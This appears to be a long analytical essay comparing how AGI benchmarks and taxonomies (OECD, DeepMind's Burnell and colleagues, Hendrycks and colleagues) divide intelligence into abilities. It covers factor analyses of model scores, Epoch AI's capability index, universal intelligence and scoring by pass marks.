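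More than 50 outside experts worked on the OECD indicators over five years, with a separate team for each scale. They used test results where they could and their own judgement elsewhere. The vision team rated a sample of 120 computer vision applications from a database of more than 600, placing half at level 2, three at level 4 and none at level 5. It also assessed 32 component skills using the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT's answers, which are weaker evidence. The creativity team had no comprehensive benchmark and relied mostly on examples of existing systems. All this evidence is about how far AI has come on each scale, and doesn't bear on whether the nine abilities are distinct.

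The OECD's scales overlap. Three of the language scale's six dimensions, access to knowledge, reasoning and learning, also appear in other scales. The teams also didn't fully coordinate. The OECD admits in its *Overview of current AI capabilities* that hallucination appears at different levels on different scales. The knowledge team expected AI to overcome it only at level 5, while the metacognition team placed the critical evaluation of one's own knowledge at level 3. The OECD also admits that some teams compared AI with average people and others with experts. It drafted a tenth scale, for consciousness, but left it out of the beta version.

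The ratings describe the best systems of November 2024, and every rating is level 2 or 3. The OECD planned a first update for the start of 2026. OECD (2026), a working paper on how exposed occupations are to AI, still uses the same nine domains.

### Where each list puts the same ability

| Ability | Burnell and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | no single faculty: comprehension in perception, production in generation, new languages in learning | reading and writing; speech in auditory processing | own scale |
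| Mathematics | reasoning; problem solving | own domain | problem solving |
| Spatial ability | perception, memory, executive functions and problem solving | visual processing; navigation in working memory | vision; problem solving |
| Social ability | own composite faculty | parts of reasoning, knowledge and visual processing | own scale |
| Metacognition | own faculty | no domain; avoiding hallucinations counts in retrieval | own scale, with critical thinking |
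| Creativity | no faculty; related skills in executive functions, memory and problem solving | no domain; fluency of ideas counts in retrieval | own scale |
| Skill acquisition | learning | long-term memory storage; partly reasoning | knowledge, learning and memory |
| Knowledge | memory | own domain | knowledge, learning and memory |
| Speed | outside the faculties | own domain | no scale; time limits in manipulation |
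| Physical action | motor control in generation | excluded, except moving a pointer | manipulation; robotic intelligence |

Some of these differences are only in how abilities are grouped and named. Burnell and colleagues put mental rotation under executive functions and Hendrycks and colleagues put it under visual processing, but either way a tester shows the system a shape and asks it to find the same shape rotated. Burnell and colleagues have no heading for language, but a benchmark built on their list would still include reading, writing, listening and speaking.

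Headings matter when testers combine the results under each one, because a strength can then hide a weakness. Memory is the best example. The OECD has a single scale for knowledge, learning and memory, on which it placed large language models at level 3, the highest overall rating it gave in any domain. It noted that these models could not learn in real time, but their broad knowledge was enough for level 3. Hendrycks and colleagues score knowledge and memory storage separately, and GPT-5 got nine out of ten for knowledge and zero for storage. The two groups rated different models by different standards, but they seem to describe much the same unevenness, which a reader who saw only the OECD's level 3 could easily miss.

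Social ability shows the same effect in the other direction. Hendrycks and colleagues say they cover it through theory of mind, commonsense knowledge and the recognition of facial expressions. Theory of mind is worth 2 points out of 100, commonsense 2, and all of visual perception, which includes facial expressions, 4. A system with no social ability would lose at most 8 points, and probably fewer, because it could still recognise objects. If it were otherwise perfect, it would score above 90 and look close to AGI, which their definition sets at 100 percent. DeepMind's profile would show the same system near the bottom of the human range in one of its ten faculties.

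### Which disagreements would change a verdict

A disagreement is more serious if it decides which tasks a system has to do at all, as the one over speed does. A system that answers everything correctly but takes an hour each time could top the human range on all ten of DeepMind's faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed ten points, one for each of ten small tests, including reaction time and the speed of moving a mouse pointer. The slow system would lose most or all of these points and could never reach 100 percent on their list. GPT-5 earned three of the ten, for its speed at reading, writing and arithmetic.

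Hendrycks and colleagues include speed because CHC theory does. Burnell and colleagues agree that speed is partly cognitive, since a good strategy saves time, but they don't count it as a faculty because it also depends on hardware and network connections. Leaving it out seems better, because moving a model to faster chips could raise its AGI Score without the model learning to do anything new. Burnell and colleagues still want testers to measure speed across all the faculties and report it alongside them, because a self-driving car, for example, must recognise a hazard in time to avoid it.

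The taxonomies also differ in how much of metacognition they test. Burnell and colleagues would test whether a system's confidence matches its accuracy, whether it notices its own errors and whether it can tell where it learned something. The closest test in *A Definition of AGI* is for hallucinations, worth 4 points. In one example, the tester asks about Napoleon's South African campaign, which never took place. A system could learn to reject questions like this and still be unable to predict which tasks it will get wrong.

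CHC theory has no broad ability called metacognition, which probably explains the gap. The OECD team that wrote the metacognition scale found the ability hard to isolate from other kinds of reasoning, which is a partial defence of leaving it out. That difficulty is a reason to expect noisy scores, but it doesn't make metacognition unimportant, and Morris and colleagues had already called it a prerequisite for generality.

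The taxonomies disagree about what to test under social ability, as well as how much credit to give it. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate theory of mind with a written question about whether a shopper who picks up a can of crisps knows that the crisps inside are mouldy. Burnell and colleagues would also test whether the system can cooperate and negotiate. The OECD adds tasks such as attracting a waiter's attention or deciding when to interrupt a group. A system that answers written questions well but negotiates very badly could get full marks for theory of mind from Hendrycks and colleagues, while the other two groups would find a serious weakness.

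Only the OECD gives creativity a full scale of its own, although its own experts note that creativity has a hundred or more definitions. Burnell and colleagues doubt that testers can isolate it. People usually call a product creative if it is new and good, but what counts as good is subjective, and both qualities are arguably features of intelligent behaviour in general. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test related skills, such as producing a wide variety of ideas. Hendrycks and colleagues have similar tests but classify them under memory retrieval.

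On the OECD's creativity scale, a level 4 system is as creative as the general population and could write a funny, personal and appropriate wedding speech. Level 5 requires work on a par with the world's best creators, such as a new fashion style that dominates the market. Yet the OECD suggests level 5 on every scale as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence. Almost nobody would pass, so a system could match ordinary people in everything and still fail on creativity alone.

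The taxonomies disagree most about physical action. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". They apply this inconsistently, since they give points for a natural voice and for quick control of a mouse pointer, but a system without a body can still score 100 percent. Such a system can't get full marks on the OECD's scales, because level 5 in manipulation includes helping a person get dressed. It would be at a disadvantage even without the two robotics scales, because having a body is also one of the dimensions of social interaction, and the OECD's experts counted the lack of one against GPT-4o.

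DeepMind's position is less clear. Burnell and colleagues list the control of a body or robot under generation, together with text and speech. They say a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, but they don't say whether it needs every kind of output. A chatbot that writes very well but can't control a body could still score well if a tester averages all the generation tasks, but it would fail if the tester requires every kind of output.

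## Do abilities that are separate in people come apart in AI systems?

All three taxonomies take most of their headings from research on people, and those headings may not fit machines. Researchers can check by running a factor analysis on benchmark scores, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of intelligence tests. If language and mathematics are separate abilities in models, some models should be good at one and poor at the other, and the language and mathematics benchmarks should form separate groups.

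### From one factor to eight

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models of the GPT-3 generation and found three factors: comprehension, such as summarising a passage or answering questions about it; reasoning, mostly mathematics and pattern matching; and language modelling, or predicting the next word in a text. The three factors fitted the data poorly, as one would expect with so few models, but a second method better suited to small samples produced much the same groups.

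*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) tested CHC theory more directly. It assigned 12 tests to four of the theory's broad abilities: fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. The four-ability model failed, producing impossible negative variances for two of the abilities. The model that fit had a general factor behind all 12 tests and a smaller factor behind the knowledge and reading tests. Pairs of tests correlated at 0.73 on average in the language models, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people.

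*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found one large component that was roughly an average of all its benchmarks, and two small ones for reasoning and programming. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) also found a single general factor. But *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight factors, and Ryan Kearns's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used five.

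| Analysis | Models | Tests | Result | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | three factors | 82% together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | a general factor and a smaller one | 66% by the general factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | one large component, two small | nearly 80% by the first, 97% by all three |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | eight factors | about 85% together |
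| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | five factors, one dominant | 72% of the shared variance by the dominant one |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | one factor | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | one component | 90% |

These counts disagree partly because the researchers chose different tests. The *ADELE technical blog* points out that psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that cover most of human intelligence, and AI researchers have no equivalent. For instance, none of the 12 tests in Ilić and Gignac's study was spatial. Krakauer's five benchmarks cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programs and graduate-level science, so they couldn't reveal a separate social ability even if models had one.

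The statistical choices matter just as much. Maimon and colleagues aimed to explain 85 percent of the variance, which favours more factors, and they describe eight as a compromise between statistical support and readability. They also treated the eight skills as uncorrelated, so their method could not show how strongly the skills are correlated. Their grouping is still informative. It put two question-answering benchmarks, GPQA and TriviaQA, on different factors, because GPQA mainly requires scientific reasoning and TriviaQA requires finding evidence in documents.

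Kearns found that the number of large factors depended on how the scores were scaled, even for the same models and tests. With ordinary percentages, one factor dominated. On a logistic scale, where an improvement from 95 to 99 percent counts for much more than one from 50 to 54, there were two factors of similar size, with 41 and 37 percent of the shared variance. Factor analysis alone can't settle how many abilities models have if the answer depends on the choice of scale.

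### One number for every model

The research group Epoch AI makes the most of the general factor. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single number, using a method from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They had scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but only about a fifth of the possible combinations, because nobody runs every model on every benchmark. Their formula is

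expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that converts any number into a share between 0 and 1. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and each model has one capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get half the points. GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so on a benchmark with difficulty 1.6 and slope 2, the formula predicts 50 percent for GPT-4 and 89 percent for GPT-5. A computer estimates all the numbers together, which makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test.

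Epoch AI rescales the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very good in its own field, and publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot capture what a model can do, but they used one because it was the simplest thing to try.

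Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Tests of different abilities also correlate in people, but in AI systems the category seems to make very little difference to the correlation.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined the variation in scores that the general component does not explain. In this dataset, which left out benchmarks created before 2023, the first component accounted for only about half the variance. The second gave positive weight to long tasks such as operating a computer, and negative weight to understanding video and to very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The second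 component was only borderline significant, but it matches the finding by Ho and colleagues, in largely the same data, that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on many kinds of tasks, so raising it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all. Both explanations predict similar scores. The Claude component is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding did not also make its models of the time exceptional at advanced mathematics.

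### Why scores rise together

AI models have more obvious reasons than people to be good or bad at everything. Developers train them on much of the same internet text, with similar methods, and use more computing power for each generation. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models trained in the same way, the general component rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. The link is looser across families. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model's network), so size accounted for a little under a third of the variation in the factor.

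Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is a stand-in for size. The main evidence is that the dominant factor disappears in a statistical model that includes size. But that model also uses the logistic scale, and on that scale the dominant factor disappears even without size. A simpler calculation in the thesis is more convincing. After Kearns removed the effect of size from each test, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains part of the pattern but leaves much of it unexplained.

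Release date has a similar effect. A model from 2025 beats one from 2021 at almost anything, which is why Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* cautions that benchmarks spanning many years will show higher correlations. Krakauer found that release date explained 47 to 72 percent of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. Two benchmarks at the ends of that range would correlate at about 0.58 even if only the date connected them. When Krakauer removed the date trend, the first component still explained 77 percent of the variance, down from 90. But that 77 percent includes the difference between large and small models released in the same month.

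Krakauer also subtracted the general component, found that the remaining correlations were mostly negative, averaging −0.24, and interpreted this as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. But the subtraction itself mostly explains the result. The general component is close to a plain average of the five scores, and subtracting an average leaves five remainders that sum to zero for every model. Such remainders correlate at about −0.25 on average, whatever the models are like. Krakauer's other sign of specialisation, a fall in the general component from 92 to 64 percent once reasoning models appeared in late 2024, comes from a group of only four models.

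Many models are also closely related, because anyone can take a published model, train it a little further and upload the result under a new name. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-copies until 591 were left. Their results hardly changed, but even the 591 include many models derived from a few originals. A factor analysis that treats them as independent will make its results look more certain than they are.

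One could also control for a particular ability instead of size or time. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six areas of creativity and found that a single factor explained about 82 percent of the variance. A single factor still explained 77 percent after controlling for fluid reasoning, and the paper concludes that creativity in models is not just general capability. That conclusion seems premature, because a larger or newer model may write better stories and also invent better product ideas for reasons that a reasoning score does not capture.

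### Is language a separate ability in a language model?

*AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, by Musser, describes an argument by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that language and reasoning do not separate cleanly in language models. People can lose language through brain damage and still do mathematics, play chess or compose music, so language is a separate faculty in people. A language model learns only to predict the next word, but to do that well it has to acquire grammar and a lot of knowledge about the world. Agüera y Arcas therefore calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity.

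The 2023 analysis by Burnell and colleagues offers some evidence against this. Next-word prediction and reasoning correlated at only 0.22, although with so few models the true figure could be anywhere from slightly negative to 0.53. Instruction tuning, the additional training that teaches a model to follow requests, was associated with better reasoning and worse next-word prediction. The smallest GPT-3 model scored −0.51 for prediction, and its instruction-tuned version scored −4.00, far below any other model. Their reasoning scores were nearly the same, but both were close to the bottom, so tuning could not have lowered the score much.

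Predicting raw text is also a narrow part of language. Comprehension, which is closer to what people usually mean by "language", correlated with reasoning at 0.51. Agüera y Arcas could reply that a model learns to reason by learning to predict text, and keeps that ability after later training makes its predictions worse. The 2023 data fit that account reasonably well.

Musser also quotes two researchers who deny that current models are AGI. Joscha Bach objects that they need far too much text and computing power. That objection is irrelevant to whether language and reasoning are separate. Ben Goertzel says OpenAI's Astra lacks a creative spark. If he is right, that counts against the "AGI-complete" claim, because a model could master language without gaining creativity.

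The cases of the patients H.M. and K.F. suggest that disabling parts of a model would test whether its abilities are separate better than correlations do. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) notes that researchers can disable components of any model whose weights are public. If disabling some components ruined a model's grammar but spared its arithmetic, and disabling others did the opposite, the two abilities would be separate in that model.

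### The same test can measure something else in a model

Comparing models with people requires more than comparing models with one another. A test has *measurement invariance* between two groups if it measures the same thing in the same way in both. Psychologists often write a test score as

score = a + b × ability + noise.

For a full comparison, *a* and *b* have to be the same in both groups. If only *b* is the same, one can compare members within each group, but a difference between the group averages might come from *a* rather than from ability. Digit span clearly fails this requirement, because models routinely repeat twenty digits, which is very hard for people.

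The clearest failures come from personality questionnaires. *GYROval* (2026) describes a study in which Meyer and colleagues gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models. Such questionnaires include statements with opposite meanings, like "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and people who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. But the models that agreed more with one kind of statement also agreed more with the other. This response bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variance in models and 9 to 16 percent in people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) adds that a questionnaire can pass the usual internal consistency check in models without measuring the intended traits.

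A habit of agreeing distorts ability tests less, because they have right answers. But these tests can still be assigned to the wrong ability. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Ilić and Gignac classed it as fluid reasoning, while Burnell's team classed it as knowledge in 2023. In Ilić and Gignac's data, it correlated at 0.95 with a reading test but only at 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two tests of fluid reasoning. Neither study gave these tests to people, so the labels may be wrong even if people and models don't differ. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) points out that a failure of invariance doesn't by itself show whether the test is flawed or the construct differs between the groups.

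### Jagged profiles and the number of tests

Researchers call a system *jagged* if it is very good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others that look similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) traces the image to a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, in which AI greatly improved their work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others. Jaggedness is compatible with a strong general factor because factor analysis looks only at differences between models.

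Suppose three models score 80, 85 and 90 percent in mathematics and 10, 15 and 20 percent in spatial planning. The scores correlate perfectly, so a single factor explains all the variation between the models, even though all three are good at mathematics and bad at spatial planning.

AI systems seem to have similar strengths and weaknesses. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for several systems and found that some systems were more capable than others, but their relative strengths were broadly the same. Factual memory, language and social cognition were among the strongest abilities, and planning and object permanence were among the weakest. A factor analysis of AI systems could miss object permanence because all the systems are weak at it, just as a factor analysis of people misses it because everyone has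 it.

The unevenness becomes visible when people are in the same dataset as AI models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, extended the ECI method to human test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. A single number no longer worked, because most people do almost perfectly on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and no better than chance on graduate science questions, while many models do the opposite. On one set of science questions, skilled non-specialists got 22 percent, specialists 81 percent and the best model 95 percent. The lab therefore used four axes, which predicted left-out scores far better than one.

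At the end of August 2026, the best models were above every human group on the scientific knowledge axis. On the puzzle axis, they had probably passed the average adult but not the experts. These placements are uncertain because only 6 percent of the possible scores were available, and the analysis produced these axes only after the lab had built in assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs put the best models below the average adult on puzzles. The reversal on science questions and puzzles also appears in the raw scores, which do not depend on the assumptions.

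How many abilities to test therefore depends on what the scores are for. A few benchmarks are enough to rank current models. Burnell and colleagues suggested in 2023 that testers could save money this way, and Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on multi-step agent tasks using results from simple benchmarks and weaker models. In Ilić and Gignac's data, scores on European and American history correlated at 0.97, so a second history test adds almost nothing to a ranking.

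A general intelligence benchmark has to show where a system falls short of people, so a high correlation between two abilities across models doesn't justify dropping one of them. The correlation holds only while developers keep improving both abilities, and it doesn't reveal a weakness that all models share. Designers would do better to give candidate tests to both people and models, and to keep two tests separate whenever models beat people on one and lose to them on the other.

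## Should the list of abilities be taken from humans at all?

Giving people and models the same tests shows where they differ, but it doesn't settle where the tests should come from. Most designers start from human abilities, for good reasons. People are the only undisputed example of general intelligence. Psychologists have studied human abilities for more than a century, and testers can recruit a few hundred people to find the typical score on a new task.

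A human list also makes a low score easy to interpret. If a system plans much worse than most people, then by definition it does not match the generality of human intelligence. Whether it would also fail at long jobs, as Burnell and colleagues expect, is still untested. It might make up for poor planning by trying thousands of approaches very quickly.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, a co-author of the DeepMind framework and of "Levels of AGI", had earlier proposed a definition of intelligence that did not use a list of human abilities. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) objected that intelligence tests for people rest on assumptions about who is taking them. A machine made up only of separate programs for number sequences, shape patterns and verbal analogies might get a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless at anything else. Adding more kinds of question would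 still require deciding which kinds to add.

Legg and Hutter instead define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent and an environment take turns: the environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for guessing the number of heads. Always guessing one head is right half the time, which is the best an agent can do. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

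Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

- E contains all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen *reference machine*, an idealised computer.
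- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

The weights are necessary because E is infinite, so its members can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but it continues with 58. An intelligence test would mark 58 wrong, so it also rewards using Occam's razor.

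Full reward in an environment that takes a 10-bit program to describe adds about a thousandth to the score, compared with about a millionth for a 20-bit one. Deep Blue therefore scores very low, because chess takes a fairly long program to describe and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude learning program that records which actions brought rewards and mostly repeats the best ones scores higher, because it can exploit easy patterns in many environments. Memory and planning raise the score only as far as they increase reward.

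Nobody can compute this score exactly. To find K, one would have to rule out every shorter program, but some programs run forever and no general method can identify them all. Legg and Hutter suggest testing an agent on a random sample of environments and replacing K with a measure that is computable because it also takes running time into account. José Hernández-Orallo had already used such a measure in the C-Test, whose items include continuing the letters a, d, g, j. People who took it got plausible scores. But the C-Test consists of letter puzzles much like those in ordinary intelligence tests, so it covers far less than "all computable environments".

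### How the reference machine decides the score

The length of the shortest program, K, depends on the reference machine. Switching machines changes K by at most the length of a program that translates between them, but even a 20-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different machine could change which of two agents scores higher, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

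Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be. In one of their example environments, one first action brings full reward forever and the other brings none. They choose weights, within the theory's rules, that give this environment 99.9 percent of the total. An agent then scores above 0.999 if it happens to start with the right action and below 0.001 if it doesn't. They also prove that for any strategy a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, some choice of weights puts its score as close to the top as one likes. They call the measure "entirely subjective". They consider such extreme choices unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory rule for picking a natural machine.

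The reference machine thus determines how much each task counts, as a list of abilities does in an ordinary benchmark. The list has the advantage of setting these weights in terms that a reader can dispute.

Even with a sensible choice of machine, the formula would give little weight to most of what people care about. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments of up to 100 bits, about the size of a twelve-letter word stored on a computer, almost completely determine the score, although nearly all environments are more complex. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, because it would start with far less knowledge of conditions on Earth than other agents. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms. Their formula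 is useful for thinking about what "general" could mean, but it can't show how close a system is to matching people.

### Adaptation with limited resources

Universal intelligence ignores how much computing an agent needs. The AI researcher Pei Wang, by contrast, defines intelligence as the ability to adapt "with insufficient knowledge and resources". Legg and Hutter reply that this condition is either superfluous, because every real system has limits, or wrong. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. This is a good counterexample to treating efficiency as intelligence. The disagreement is also narrower than it seems, because universal intelligence does reward learning from little data.

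Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, follows Wang and objects to scoring software on its own, because a program's success also depends on the hardware that runs it and the world around it, including the people who judge the result. Bennett therefore compares whole systems. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and more.

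This comparison often gives no answer. Suppose a model can answer graduate science questions that a shopkeeper can't, but the shopkeeper can solve visual puzzles that the model can't. Neither can do everything the other can, so neither is more adaptable. To rank them, someone has to decide which tasks matter most.

Bennett calls human-level definitions anthropocentric and hard to quantify, but still uses a human standard for AGI, which is to adapt as generally as a human scientist. Such a system has to plan experiments, learn cause and effect, and balance exploring with using what it already knows. The AI researcher François Chollet, who measures intelligence by how well a system acquires new skills, also sets the standard for AGI at human level.

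### Paid work and practical questions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a system that works largely on its own and does better than people at most economically valuable work. A tester who follows this definition needs a list of jobs and some measure of what each is worth, but no theory of reasoning or memory. The Remote Labor Index takes a similar approach, having people compare an AI's work on real projects from freelancing platforms with a human professional's. Researchers at Epoch AI also gave six models 11 tasks from the organisation's own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the verdict on whether AI could automate that work was "not yet".

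Results like these are easy to understand and hard to dismiss as artificial. But defining general intelligence by economic value has odd consequences. Childcare would count when done for pay in a nursery but not when parents do it at home. If machines made translation almost free, translators' work would shrink as a share of the economy, and a system's rating could change even though the system hadn't. Morris and colleagues feared this definition would miss certain abilities, but they concede that markets reward some of them, since novels and films earn money and emotional intelligence may help a chief executive. They also place OpenAI's threshold at their "Exceptional" level, far above the median skilled adult.

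A failed job doesn't show which ability was lacking, so Burnell and colleagues recommend both testing abilities to explain failures and testing whole jobs to predict economic effects and decide whether to deploy a system.

A benchmark designer could also start from what people want to know about AI. Greg Burnham's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (Epoch AI, 2026) includes questions about familiar abilities, such as whether AI can learn on the fly or come up with new ideas. It also includes questions that a list of human faculties would be unlikely to suggest, such as whether AI can do AI research, which could make AI progress much faster, and how much more a system can do if it thinks for longer. This is a sensible way to decide which benchmarks to build first. But the nine questions reflect current concerns, and a system could do well on all of them and still lack an ability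 that nobody had thought to ask about.

### Can a finite benchmark stand for general ability?

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no dataset can measure general ability. They compare benchmarks that claim to do so to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum has a room for carrots, a room for things that tickle, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside, and it could not hold everything however many rooms it added.

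Their main examples are ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English language tests. GLUE's creators collected 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues and narrowed them down partly for practical reasons, such as licensing. The resulting tests mostly required judgements about single sentences or pairs of sentences and included little on negation. About 45 percent of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States and about 1 percent from China. Yet in 2021 Microsoft described a model's above-human score on GLUE's successor as an important milestone toward general AI.

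Raji and colleagues set AGI aside and discuss claims about general vision or general language understanding, but their argument applies at least as strongly to AGI. They object that benchmark designers chose their tasks arbitrarily, when they should have chosen them systematically or based them on a theory of the abilities involved. A good list of abilities would largely answer that objection. They also object that every dataset is finite and reflects a particular time, place and point of view, which no list can change.

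A finite sample can still support a limited claim. If testers draw 300 tasks at random from a large pool and a system passes all of them, they can be 95 percent confident that it would fail no more than about 1 in 100 tasks in the pool. But nobody has a pool of all cognitive tasks, so the claim holds only for the pool the designers built, such as written reasoning problems in English. The list of abilities helps to describe what that pool contains and leaves out. Raji and colleagues could accept this, since they recommend tests of concrete, well-defined tasks.

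Legg and Hutter make a similar point about random numbers. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so mathematicians run many tests and conclude only that it seems random by those tests. If they defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Likewise, AGI should not mean "whatever passes this benchmark", because developers could then build a system that passes and can do little else.

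### Does physical action belong on the list?

Whether a benchmark should require physical skills depends on the claim it is meant to support. Much paid work is manual, so a system without a body would not meet OpenAI's definition, taken literally. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI means it literally, because the company closed its robotics research division in 2021. Gary Marcus's kitchen task also requires a body. It is a variant of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's "coffee test", in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home.

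The best argument against requiring a body, if AGI is about cognitive tasks, is that paralysed people are still generally intelligent. Bennett would object that no mind can be judged apart from its body, because every body makes some things easier and others harder. That is a good reason for testers to report what sensors and controls a system had, but it doesn't show that an AGI needs arms. Morris and colleagues also mention that AI's physical skills seem to lag behind its other skills, but a benchmark should reveal such gaps, so the lag can't justify leaving physical skills out.

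A benchmark that excludes robots can still test understanding of the physical world. Burnham asks whether AI could talk a less-skilled technician through repairing a broken machine on a factory floor, which seemed out of reach in August 2026. The technician does the physical work, but the system has to understand how the parts fit together and what might have gone wrong. Tasks like this belong in a cognitive benchmark. Robot control could have a separate score for people who want to automate a warehouse, for example, and others could ignore it.

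### Abilities that people lack

People who design tests tend to favour their own senses. Legg and Hutter note that rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through other senses, so a researcher who tested rats only with pictures would underestimate them. Testing AI against a list of human abilities could lead to similar mistakes.

Many apparently non-human abilities are only new ways of doing familiar tasks. A car with lidar measures distances that a driver judges by eye, and an image model produces illustrations that a person would draw by hand. If a benchmark scores what a system achieves rather than how, it can still compare both with people.

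Other abilities have no human counterpart. Morris and colleagues mention decoding thoughts from brain signals and communicating with animals, and they count such skills towards the breadth of a superhuman system. Percentiles are useless here, because even a system that decodes one word in ten from a brain scan outperforms everyone. Testers would have to report an absolute result, such as the share of words decoded correctly. They should keep it separate from the comparison with people, so that it can't offset a failure at something most people can do.

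## How is an ability turned into tests and a score?

After deciding to test knowledge of natural science, for example, a benchmark designer still has to choose the questions and decide how many right answers are enough and whether the system may look things up. Researchers have proposed three main ways to make these choices. Hendrycks and colleagues set a pass mark for each ability. Burnell and colleagues would give people and AI systems the same tasks and compare the results. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate how demanding each question is and look for the level at which a system starts to fail.

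### Pass marks

Science is worth 2 of the 100 points in the AGI Score of Hendrycks and colleagues. A system gets one point if it is proficient in physics, chemistry or biology, and both points if it is proficient in at least two of them. Proficiency in chemistry means the top grade in the Advanced Placement exam, which American high-school students take for college credit. Other abilities have similar rules:

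- Arithmetic (2 points): the system answers more than 95 percent of the GSM8K word problems correctly.
- Induction (4 points): the system completes visual patterns from two private sets of Raven's matrices, a common intelligence test. It gets nothing if it does worse than the median person, one point from the 50th percentile and two from the 90th. The testers then repeat the test with the patterns described in words.
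- Story recall (1 point): the system reads a 3,000-word story, goes through 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then answers questions about the plot in a new session.

A good benchmark result is usually not enough by itself. The tester should also try reworded or similar questions, in case the developer trained the system on the test. Hendrycks and colleagues leave the final decision to the tester, which lets testers switch to better tests as they appear, and accept that testers may reach different totals. The published totals have no margin of error, so it is hard to tell how much another tester's total might differ.

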